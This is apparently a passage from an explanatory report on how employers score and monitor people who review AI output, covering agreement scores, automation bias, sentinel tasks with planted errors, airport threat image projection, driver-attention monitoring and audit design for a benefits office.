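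The recommendation may not account for the whole rise, because the same law required judges to consider the risk rating, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges were already using the ratings in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, whom judges would hardly need a rating to recognise as low risk.

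Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that she followed the state's advice. Some of the blame may then go to the legislature, as Albright told McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*. This explanation fits the results, but the study measured bail decisions, not the judges' reasons. Some judges may have thought they had a duty to respect the legislature's wishes, or may have found it easier to agree than to explain why they disagreed.

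Cover would also affect the reviewer in the audit model. If the system's designers took half the blame for each wrong output she approved, her threshold would rise from 50% to 67% even with equal audit rates. The umpire's threshold rose in the same way when a wrong "out" call became twice as bad for her.

People often resist this kind of pressure. Even after the 15-point rise from 31%, Kentucky's judges still required money bail in about half of the cases where the state advised against it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk-assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the advice. Releasing more defendants without money bail need not lower incarceration, since some of them would otherwise have paid it and gone home.

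### A score for agreeing with the consensus

The largest study of people scored on their agreement comes from Community Notes, a programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Software calculated the verdict on each note and then scored the volunteers against it. The volunteers were not overseeing an AI system in the period studied, but they faced the same incentive as an overseer scored by a second AI system.

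The software models each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for its high ratings and its estimated helpfulness stays low. The public sees a note only if this estimate is at least 0.4, so a note generally needs support from people who usually disagree with each other.

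In September 2022, the platform introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a volunteer's rating matches the eventual verdict and falls when it does not. New volunteers must reach a minimum score before they can write notes, so the penalty for disagreeing with the verdict is being kept from writing them.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed volunteers' viewpoints from public ratings and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022.

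| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Correlation between shared viewpoint and rating, 1,202 established raters | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| First notes that became publicly "helpful", controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| First notes that became publicly "helpful", other topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |

The first two rows are consistent with volunteers on the minority side moving towards the expected verdict. Between October and January, volunteers who had joined before the change moved towards the majority by 0.049 on the viewpoint scale (95% interval 0.033 to 0.067), while newcomers did not move. An influx of people with different opinions would not by itself produce that difference.

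Minority volunteers also seem to have changed which notes they rated. The share of their ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points compared with other volunteers (p = 0.028), but they did not rate fewer notes overall. The audit model leaves out this way of protecting an agreement score. An overseer who can choose her cases may leave the disputed ones to others, even though a second opinion is most useful in those cases.

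Alimohammadi and colleagues also explain that collecting more ratings would not correct for conformity, because averaging cancels out random errors but not a shared guess about the verdict. In their model, a volunteer reports a weighted average of her own opinion and the verdict she expects. If everyone privately rates a note at 0.2, expects a verdict of 0.8 and gives that expectation a weight of 40%, the average rating is 0.44 whether 10 people take part or 10,000.

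#### How far to trust the before-and-after comparison

At about the same time, the platform relaxed its definition of "helpful", which raised the share of helpful notes on all topics. It made notes visible to all US users in October 2022, and Elon Musk bought the company at the end of that month. Any of these changes could have affected who took part and what they disagreed about. Alimohammadi and colleagues call their comparison of controversial and other topics descriptive and say it cannot identify the cause.

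The measurements also depend on the method. In the months after the change, the share of established volunteers on the minority side fell by 6.6 points when measured with the platform's 2022 code, but by 3.0 points with its 2025 code. The researchers' main program for sorting notes by topic could not classify 64% of them, and it agreed with each of two AI classifiers on only about 11% of the notes that both had classified. All three showed a similar broad pattern for controversial topics, which is reassuring, but agreement on individual notes would have been more so.

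The study has no independent record of which notes were accurate. Minority volunteers may have started hiding good judgements, or they may have become fairer to notes they disliked. The evidence that people's ratings moved towards the consensus is reasonably good, but it does not show that the ratings got worse.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose scoring volunteers on consistency instead. Each volunteer's weight is one divided by the variance of the part of her ratings that the formula above does not predict. A volunteer whose ratings typically miss the prediction by 0.1 would count nine times as much as one whose ratings miss by 0.3, even if the first always sides with the minority. On later data, this weighting reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%.

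However, the improvement is in predicting what people will say, not in finding out who is right. A volunteer with a predictable prejudice would keep her influence. No one has shown how volunteers would behave if they knew the platform scored them this way.

### Timers and quality scores for AI raters

The working conditions of people who rate and label AI output for a living suggest that a score is only one of the pressures on their judgement. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them between April and July 2025.

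About 69% of respondents had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of them said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. Most respondents (86%) found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear. Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay. One worker got his account back after three months and concluded that he had been suspended because of automated flagging alone.

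A rater at Telus, which supplies data workers to Google, described having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. If the rater took ten minutes, Telus paid for five. Telus raters reported earning $14 an hour, so taking ten minutes would cut their pay to $7 an hour. This penalty applies whether the rating is right or wrong, so it discourages careful review.

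Workers also described having to prove that they were not at fault. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture, said her team spent about a quarter of the day on complaints about errors, searching old versions to show that the client's AI tool had introduced the errors. A former Outlier rater who specialized in business said a non-specialist had marked down his work. Managers sometimes told raters in this position to raise their average with more good work instead of appealing.

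All of these findings are self-reported. The union and its partner recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, and did not check the accuracy of their ratings. The survey is good evidence that some raters work under these conditions and believe accuracy suffers, but it does not measure how many labels are wrong as a result or whether the mistakes tend towards accepting AI output.

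The audit model suggests that reviewers might lean toward accepting the AI's answer when their scores depend on agreement with other raters. Suppose three people check an AI answer with a subtle error that each has a 20% chance of noticing, and the majority verdict counts as correct. Expertise is most needed for errors like this, but a rater who spots the error is outvoted and marked down if both of the others miss it, which happens 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). For such errors, scoring by majority vote is equivalent to scoring by an AI that shares 64% of the first system's mistakes, which is well above the level at which overriding stops being worthwhile.

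### When having to answer for a decision helps

Scoring reviewers on agreement is one way to hold them accountable. Psychologists have studied more general forms of accountability as a remedy for automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of looking for evidence. This bias causes errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) warned in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* that aids meant to reduce human error may simply change the types of errors people make.

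In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000), participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss events the aid failed to flag and less likely to follow the aid when it was wrong. They were judged on whether their decisions were right, which could require disagreeing with the aid.

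By contrast, *Automation Bias*, a flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that an airline could create the feeling. It does suggest that extra scrutiny adds little for professionals who already take responsibility, as with the extra audits of the contented call-centre employees.

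Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability sometimes reduces bias, sometimes increases it and sometimes has no effect. People are most likely to think harder if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they must answer to someone well informed who cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. When they know that person's views, they tend to express similar ones.

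An agreement score fails the last condition because the reviewer sees the AI's answer before she decides. If she knows that this answer usually matches the one the scoring system rewards, she knows her audience's view of nearly every case. Experience may not stop her from tailoring her decisions to that view. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

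Lerner and Tetlock's conditions also favour asking how someone reached a decision over judging only its result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter, describes experimental evidence for asking about the process but also notes blind spots in that research. Under this approach, a reviewer would record what she checked and why she trusted or rejected the AI's answer. If she caught an error that the scoring AI had missed, she would then have evidence to support her judgement.

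She could also learn to write convincing reasons for decisions she had barely considered. The rule has to cover approvals too, at least for a sample of cases, because if she has to explain only her overrides, as the Kentucky judges did, the paperwork gives her another reason to approve.

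## Keeping human checkers of AI attentive

A reviewer has to notice that an AI system's answer is wrong before she can explain why. This gets harder as AI improves, because people overlook errors more often when errors are rare. When errors are rare, an employer who pays for accuracy also has to pay far more to make careful checking worthwhile. Employers can respond by planting errors for reviewers to find or by monitoring whether reviewers seem attentive.

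### Rare errors are easier to miss

Psychologists study rare errors with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray image of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of cancer screening, cites an experiment in which people missed targets four times as often when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% of images or fewer contain one. Experience doesn't remove the problem, which also affects radiologists and US airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The paper adds that drivers overlook road hazards more often when hazards become rare.

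*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no sign of the effect, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. Rarity may therefore make plausible AI mistakes harder to spot, but not obvious ones.

People miss rare targets partly because their decision thresholds change. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people find a smaller share of them but also raise fewer false alarms. They also look at fewer of the objects in each image, so they have less evidence for their decisions.

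The model of the parts inspector shows how much a threshold alone could matter. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 overrides an AI system whenever she is more than 50% sure it is wrong, which minimizes her total mistakes. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 outputs.

| AI error rate | AI errors | Errors she catches | Correct outputs she overrides | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
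| 20% | 200 | 124 | 36 | 112 |
| 10% | 100 | 46 | 16 | 70 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

With the best AI system, an output has to look extremely suspicious before it is more likely to be wrong than right, so the checker approves almost everything. She isn't being lazy or careless. The finished work is far better than with the worst system, but she contributes almost nothing to it. On average, her review removes one error and adds half of one. An employer who considers missed errors much worse than wrong overrides would have to persuade her to override on weaker suspicion.

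People who check real AI output also miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos, and planted errors in some of the ratings experts reviewed. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which implies a sensitivity of about 1.1. Errors were not rare in this test, since about a quarter of the ratings were wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

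### Why pay for accuracy loses its force

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A checker who approves everything is right as often as the AI is, so pay for accuracy mostly rewards her for the AI's work.

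Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use a model that makes the cost easy to calculate. An AI system is wrong with probability p. The checker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also her chance of correcting an AI error, and this effort costs her e²/2. If she earns R for each correct answer, she expects to gain

R × (1 − p + p × e) − e²/2

per item. Extra effort is worth R × p to her and costs her e, so she chooses e = R × p. An employer who wants her to catch half of the errors (e = 0.5) must therefore set R at 0.5 ÷ p.

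| AI error rate | Pay per correct answer | Expected pay per item | Errors she corrects per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 100 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 5 |

Her effort costs her 0.125 per item in both cases. With the better AI system, the employer pays 22 times as much and gets a twentieth as many corrections.

Knowledge at Wharton lists three ways a firm might react: delay advanced AI, stop checking and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. In this example, the less reliable system would be a poor choice because 10% of its answers are still wrong after the checker corrects half of its errors, compared with 1% for the better system without any checking. A weaker system makes more sense if its failures are predictable, because people then know where to look.

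Yin and colleagues extend the paradox from a fixed rate per correct answer to any payment that depends only on observed accuracy, including random spot checks, bonuses for a high average and scores for agreeing with other workers. As the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit. For a risk-neutral worker, it grows at least as fast as 1/p under a fixed rate and at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p under other rules.

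The proof, however, requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every AI error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do better for a while. Suppose the AI errs 1% of the time, and the employer pays 82 for each batch of 100 items with no mistakes left, and nothing for other batches. The checker's best choice is again an effort of 0.5, but her expected pay is only about 0.50 per item.

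This bonus has serious drawbacks. The checker would lose it on 39% of batches despite her effort, while someone who checked nothing would still earn it on 37%. The employer would also have to know the right answer to all 100 items, in which case it may not need a checker. And if the AI improved, the employer would have to keep lengthening the batches to stop the cost from rising.

The model also assumes that pay cannot fall below zero, which rules out fines. If the employer could fine the checker 50 for each wrong answer, she would choose the same effort and expect to lose only 0.25 per item. A wage of 0.375 per item would cover the fines and her effort. But a single mistake would cost her the wages for 133 items, and few people would accept such a job. As in the deterrence model, a penalty that costs the employer little on average can ruin a worker who incurs it.

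### When people stop checking

Workers can suddenly stop checking AI output as AI improves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, give it to an AI system and verify the result, or give it to the system without verifying. She weighs her chance of success against the time and effort each option takes. Small differences in her ability to verify can move her abruptly from one option to another. If real workers behave this way, a manager may not see a gradual decline in checking before it stops.

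*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. The best policy in the study let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones. Also showing people the AI's predictions added negligible benefit.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long someone should check a draft if she counts the later cost of a missed error as her own. In his example, it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 to fix it, and 600 to deal with it if nobody finds it in time. The chance that an error survives V minutes of checking is e^(−V/5), where e is now the mathematical constant of about 2.718. She minimizes the total expected time by checking for

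V = 5 × ln(p ÷ 0.0085) minutes

if the AI's error rate p is above 0.85%, and not at all if it is below. At an error rate of 10% she checks for about 12 minutes, and at 1% for less than one. In both cases 0.85% of the finished drafts contain an error. A better AI system therefore saves her time but doesn't improve the finished work until it is good enough to use unchecked.

In this model, a checker who trusts the AI too much lets many errors through. If she believes the AI errs 1% of the time when it really errs 10% of the time, she checks for less than a minute, and about 8.5% of her drafts go out with an error. A manager who looked only at time spent would think she was the most efficient person on the team.

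Lijo's calculation also implies that an employer should sometimes stop asking for checks. But to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the employer would need to audit 352 drafts without finding an error. Lijo tested some of the model's predictions, but on AI reviewers rather than people. An important difference between human reviewers and his ideal worker is that somebody else usually deals with the errors human reviewers miss.

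### Paying people to find planted errors

Yin and colleagues solve the paradox by hiding sentinel tasks, which contain planted errors, among the ordinary items and paying the checker a bonus for each planted error she corrects. If a share s of items are sentinels and the bonus is b, a checker who puts in effort e expects to gain s × b × e − e²/2 per item, so she chooses e = s × b. If 5% of items are sentinels and the bonus is 10, her effort is 0.5 and her expected bonus is 0.25 per item.

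The AI's error rate does not appear in this formula, so the bonus costs the employer the same whether the AI errs 20% of the time or 1%. At 1%, the bonus costs about 1/200 as much as paying for each correct answer. Because the checker can't tell which items are sentinels, she puts the same effort into every item and catches half of the real errors too. The employer still has to pay for making the sentinels and for the time she spends checking them.

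#### What the bonus depends on

The method fails if the checker can recognise the sentinels. She would then check them thoroughly, ignore everything else and earn 0.50 per item on average. The employer would pay twice as much for no real corrections, and her sentinel score would be perfect. Partial recognition does less damage. If she thinks an ordinary item has a 4% chance of being a sentinel instead of 5%, her effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

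Yin and colleagues suggest reusing genuine AI mistakes that people corrected in the past, since they don't look artificial. It is easier to create many errors by altering correct outputs, but these may not resemble the AI's natural mistakes. Old mistakes have a similar weakness if a new model fails in different ways, because people may become good at finding errors the new model no longer makes.

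Sentinels also give a checker no incentive unless she knows about them. In the model, the employer announces how common they are and what each is worth, and she responds rationally. Money may be less effective in practice than in the model, because people can't fully control their attention. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward.

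The most questionable simplification is that the checker never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. With an AI error rate of 1%, sentinels on 5% of items raise the share of wrong outputs she sees to about 6%. In the parts-inspector model, she would adjust her threshold and catch 3.5 instead of 1 of the 10 real errors in 1,000 ordinary outputs. But she would also override about 9 correct outputs instead of 0.5, so total mistakes would rise from 9.5 to about 15.

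That trade of more wrong overrides for fewer missed errors is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than about three times as bad as a wrong override. A bonus that rewards only catching errors gives the checker a reason to override even more. An employer can counter this by also scoring the checker on items that the employer knows the AI got right.

Yin and colleagues simulated the workers, so their experiments cannot show how people respond to any of this. The simulated annotators chose their effort by the formula above, and the data came from a US post-election survey and a protein study. For the same statistical precision, the sentinel method needed about 80% less money than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. It still did better when the annotators responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the employer expected. The savings are therefore fairly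 robust to how strongly people respond, but not to people recognizing the sentinels or to wrong overrides.

#### Known-answer items in data labelling

Companies that label data already use items with known answers to screen workers, weight their labels, and trigger bonuses or penalties. These items test attention poorly if an AI system suggests the label and is usually right. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, 100 randomly chosen items would contain one mistake on average, so a worker who accepted every suggestion would score about 99%. Distinguishing her from a careful colleague requires items with wrong suggestions, along with items with correct ones to check whether she rejects too many.

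Some labelling tasks have no right answer, so annotators can't be tested with planted items whose answers are known. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who choose which of two AI responses they prefer. Careful people can disagree about that, so comparing an annotator with an expert is a poor test of effort. The paper proposes monitoring whether each annotator's choices are consistent with one another. This could expose random clicking, though presumably not a simple habit such as always preferring the longer response.

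### Projected threats at airports

Airports have more experience with planted targets than most employers. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, and record whether the screener reports it. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar or inspected industrial goods.

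Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million artificial threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The screeners knew about the system, which added these images to about 2.9% of bags and told them immediately whether a threat they had reported was artificial. The European Union requires extra training for screeners with low scores, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

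The scores do help predict how well screeners find real prohibited items. The airport also sent people through security carrying such items, and screeners found them in 79% of about 1,200 covert tests. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners were better at detecting projected threats than real items, so a screener who scores 90% probably finds fewer than 90% of real threats.

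Individual scores are also imprecise. A screener whose true detection rate is 80% could score anywhere from about 72% to 88% on 100 images by chance alone. When scores have consequences, Buser and colleagues recommend using enough images that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. Depending on the half-year, this required between 159 and 324 images per screener. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen too few, so a penalty for a low score would have depended partly on luck.

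Average scores rose during the four years. Screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognise images they had seen before. The data are not enough to separate these explanations. The data also contain no usable record of false alarms, so a screener who simply reported more bags would have looked more skilled.

Screeners' recognition of artificial images seems to be a fairly small problem. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, gave 83 professional screeners a simulated task with images from a real airport. In about one image in six, the projected item lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to find. Without these flaws, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to about 12.8%. Scores are distorted more by images of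 simple bags, where a real attacker would be less likely to hide a bomb. Leaving these images out lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

It is less certain that projected threats help screeners find real ones, because Buser and colleagues had no comparison group without projection. Laboratory results are mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including responding more slowly and working in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

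Planted targets can cause a new kind of mistake. A screener who has only ever found artificial threats may report something suspicious, learn that the system did not plant it, and conclude that the bag is safe. An overseer of an AI system could make the same mistake if every error she had found had been a test. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests that use real items.

### Drivers who look attentive

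Cars with partial automation steer and keep their distance from other vehicles, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. She is a human overseer, and the car monitors whether she is paying attention. The Tesla that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied did this with a sensor in the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no movement, the car showed a reminder, then sounded increasingly insistent alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and locked her out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

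IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports how 14 people new to Autopilot behaved over a month. They drove about 12,000 miles with it on and received 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so about half were false alarms if they are treated as a test of whether hands were on the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated past the first reminder. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

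| First to fourth week | Change |
|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | Up 26% |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Down 64% |
| Looking away, other activities and hands off the wheel around reminders | Up |

The threat of a lockout deterred drivers from ignoring the alarm, but not from taking their attention off the road. They learned to nudge the wheel in time, and some then went back to what they had been doing. A company that counted only escalated warnings would have concluded that drivers had become much more attentive.

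The study was small and had no group that drove without reminders, so it cannot show whether drivers would have been even less attentive without them. An earlier IIHS study of another system, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found that the chance that a driver seemed disengaged more than doubled over a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist.

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would be harder to fool than a wheel sensor, but people can look at a danger without understanding that they need to act. In a 2018 test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues, people supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes before the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers crashed into the object while looking at it. Many presumably expected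 the automation to stop the car.

Software that monitors an office worker has the same limitation. It can record that a claims handler opened every document and spent four minutes on the file, but not whether she compared the AI's figures with the receipts. Sentinel tasks, which contain planted errors, come closer to testing understanding because she has to find the error to pass. But they would not have revealed the problem on the test track if the planted errors had been of a kind drivers already expected.

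### Whether being watched preserves attention

Attention also fades within a single shift. When people watch for rare events, their performance often declines within the first 30 minutes, or after five to ten minutes if the task is very demanding, according to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation-security research centre. One study of airport screeners found a decline after ten minutes when the workload was high. The European Union limits continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time.

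Being watched can slow the decline, at least in a simple task. In a 1963 experiment, Bruce Bergum and Donald Lehr had National Guard trainees watch a circle of lamps that lit up in sequence and report any that failed. Some trainees worked alone, while others expected occasional visits from an officer or sergeant. In the last part of the session, those working alone missed 64% of the failures, while those expecting visits missed 20%.

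That effect is large, but it may not carry over to monitoring by software, because soldiers have unusual reasons to impress an officer. Victoria Claypoole and James Szalma (2019) found that electronic monitoring could also improve performance on a task requiring sustained attention. But a higher average doesn't necessarily mean that performance declines more slowly over time, and a laboratory session is much shorter than months of work under the same camera.

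The tasks also differ from checking AI output. A lamp fails for a moment, and anyone who is not looking misses it. A medical image, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, stays in view until the expert moves on. An AI-written report does too, so a reviewer can miss an error because she stops searching too early or doesn't understand what she reads. Monitoring may keep her at the task for longer, but Kalischko and Riedl's review found that it affected performance less favourably when tasks were difficult, and finding a plausible mistake in a long report is much harder than noticing a dark lamp.

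## Designing AI monitoring of workers and of human overseers

An employer who monitors workers has to decide what to record, which work to check, who sets the correct answer, how many false flags to tolerate, who sees the scores, what consequences to attach, and how workers can contest a score. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to recommend whether to pay or refuse each claim. A caseworker approves or overrides each recommendation, and a second AI system monitors her. The office could set up the monitoring in either of these ways:

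| Decision | Agreement scoring | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| What to record | Minutes per claim and agreement with the second AI | Her decision, her reasons and the evidence she had |
| Which claims to check | All of them | A random 10% of approvals and 10% of overrides |
| Who sets the correct answer | The second AI | An experienced colleague who sees the file but no earlier decision |
| False flags | No limit | Another colleague must confirm each error |
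| Who sees the score | Her manager | The caseworker and a coach |
| Consequence | A warning for a low score | Coaching, with discipline only after a separate investigation |
| How to contest it | Ask the manager | Ask someone who took no part in the audit |

### What to record

A time target for claims gives the caseworker a reason to hurry. There is good evidence from real workplaces that people work towards whatever their employer records, as truck drivers did with their logged hours and medical-device employees did with their query counts. The office still needs to know how long claims take so that it can hire enough staff, but it only needs team averages for that.

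A record of what the caseworker saw is more useful for judging her decisions. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on an EU discussion forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, her organisation may be unable to show which version of the model she used or what information she had. In the benefits office, a payslip might arrive a week after the caseworker refused a claim. Without a record of what she saw, an auditor who found the payslip in the file might think she had overlooked it.

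Having to write down reasons could also make a person think harder, but it takes time, and the evidence for this benefit comes mainly from laboratory experiments on accountability.

Some employers record much more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists webcam images of facial expressions, body temperature, sweat and the frequency of bathroom visits among the things employers can track. None of these measures can show whether a caseworker understood a claim. A caseworker who looks away from the screen may be working out whether two documents contradict each other. More invasive monitoring is also associated with worse attitudes among workers, although the evidence is mostly correlational.

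### Which claims to check

Auditing overrides more often than approvals raises the caseworker's override threshold. To avoid this, the office has to audit both at the same *rate*, not in the same number. Suppose she reviews 1,000 claims, approves 938 recommendations and overrides 62. If the office audited 31 of each, it would check half of her overrides and about 3% of her approvals. A caseworker who cared only about avoiding penalties would then override only when she was about 94% sure that the AI was wrong.

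If the office audits 10% of both approvals and overrides, it checks only about six overrides per 1,000 claims, too few to learn much from. It could audit half of the overrides and give five times as much weight to errors found in approvals. Errors of both kinds would then count equally on average, but a single wrong approval that happened to be audited could ruin the overseer's score. A simpler solution is to audit some extra overrides and leave them out of the score.

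The sample also has to include claims on which the caseworker and both AI systems agreed, because an error they all made will not show up anywhere else. It should cover both payments and refusals, because if the office mainly discovered wrong payments, the caseworker would have a reason to refuse doubtful claims.

The case for auditing approvals and overrides at equal rates is based on a model of penalties and on evidence from tennis and baseball umpires. None of the studies described earlier varied the two rates separately, so the size of the effect in an office is unknown.

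### Who sets the correct answer

If the office treats the second AI's answer as correct, the caseworker is wrongly flagged whenever she corrects a mistake that both systems make. The office cannot measure how often this happens by comparing the two systems, because they agree on those claims. It needs someone to decide a sample of claims independently.

The colleague who does the audit should not see the AI's recommendation or the caseworker's decision, because people tend to adjust their judgements towards views they already know. This also makes the audit slower than an ordinary review. Even then, the audit will confirm any misreading of a rule that everyone in the office shares. Appeal tribunal rulings provide an outside check, but mainly on refusals, since few claimants appeal a decision to pay them.

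If experienced colleagues disagree about a claim because the rules are ambiguous, the office should clarify the rules instead of marking the caseworker down.

### How many false flags to tolerate

Independent auditors also make mistakes, and even a low error rate produces many false flags. Suppose the caseworker gets 70 of 1,000 audited claims wrong, and each auditor judges 5% of claims wrongly. If another auditor rechecks only the claims on which the first auditor and the caseworker disagree, the results change as follows:

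| Rule for counting an error | Real errors flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor disagrees with her | 67 | 47 | 41% |
| Two auditors disagree with her | 63 | 2 | 4% |

The recheck adds only about 11% to the number of audits, because the auditor and the caseworker agree on most claims. It also causes the office to miss about three or four real errors it would otherwise have flagged. The calculation assumes that the auditors' mistakes are unrelated. Colleagues with the same training probably share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

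The office should also compare false-flag rates between caseworkers. Someone who handles disability claims with long medical histories may get more false flags than someone who handles simple claims, just as a worker's accent can affect call-scoring software. There is good reason to think false flags weaken incentives and seem unfair, but there is little direct evidence on what rate workers will accept.

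### Who sees the score

Workers had better attitudes when employers told them more about monitoring, so the caseworker should at least see her own results. She should get them after she has made her decision, because she could copy the second AI's opinion if she saw it beforehand.

In the audit design, only a coach sees the caseworker's individual results, while her manager sees the team's error rate and most common mistakes. This resembles the arrangement in which an intermediary holds the key that identifies airline pilots. The second AI can still show the caseworker and her coach decisions that deserve another look, without putting its disagreements on her disciplinary record.

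The evidence for separating coaching from discipline is suggestive. Aviation has kept them separate for decades, but without a controlled trial. The curtain experiment in the phone factory and the study of imagined telephone sales also support the idea, but neither tested a strict separation.

A complete barrier would also be dangerous. If the coach found a caseworker approving her friends' fraudulent claims, keeping quiet would harm everyone else. The office therefore needs to publish a short list of exceptions and keep to it. Staff who learn that a manager has used coaching records in an ordinary disciplinary case will have little reason to discuss their mistakes again.

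### What consequence to attach

A small number of audits is a poor basis for discipline, even if every audit is accurate. Suppose the caseworker reviews 500 claims a month and the office audits 50 of them. Her true error rate is 7%, so auditors should find three or four errors. If the office warned anyone with at least seven errors (14% of the sample), she would have about a 6% chance of a warning each month and about a 50% chance of at least one over a year. An office with 20 equally good caseworkers would issue about one warning a month through luck alone.

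After a year, the office would have audited 600 of her decisions, and an average caseworker would almost never reach 14%. Waiting for more data therefore protects good workers, but it exposes claimants to a bad one for longer. The office can start coaching before it has enough evidence for discipline, since unnecessary coaching does much less harm than an unjustified warning.

A manager can investigate some conduct without waiting for a year of audits, for example if the records show that a caseworker approved 200 claims without opening the files. The caseworker might have been reading paper copies, so a person should ask her before the office acts. Sentinel tasks can also help detect this kind of neglect if the office plants correct recommendations as well as wrong ones.

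Penalties can deter deliberate misconduct, as the audits of the fundraising call centre and the fall in restaurant theft suggest. The better-supported worry about penalising honest mistakes is that people stop reporting them. The evidence therefore favours different consequences for misconduct and honest mistakes, but it comes from several industries, and no study compared complete systems.

### How to contest a score

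A right to contest a score does little good if workers don't use it. An appeal might take a caseworker an hour, while a single flag has almost no effect on her until she has collected ten. She may let each flag stand and then find she has to contest a year's worth of them. Baseball players left many wrong calls unchallenged even though an appeal took them seconds.

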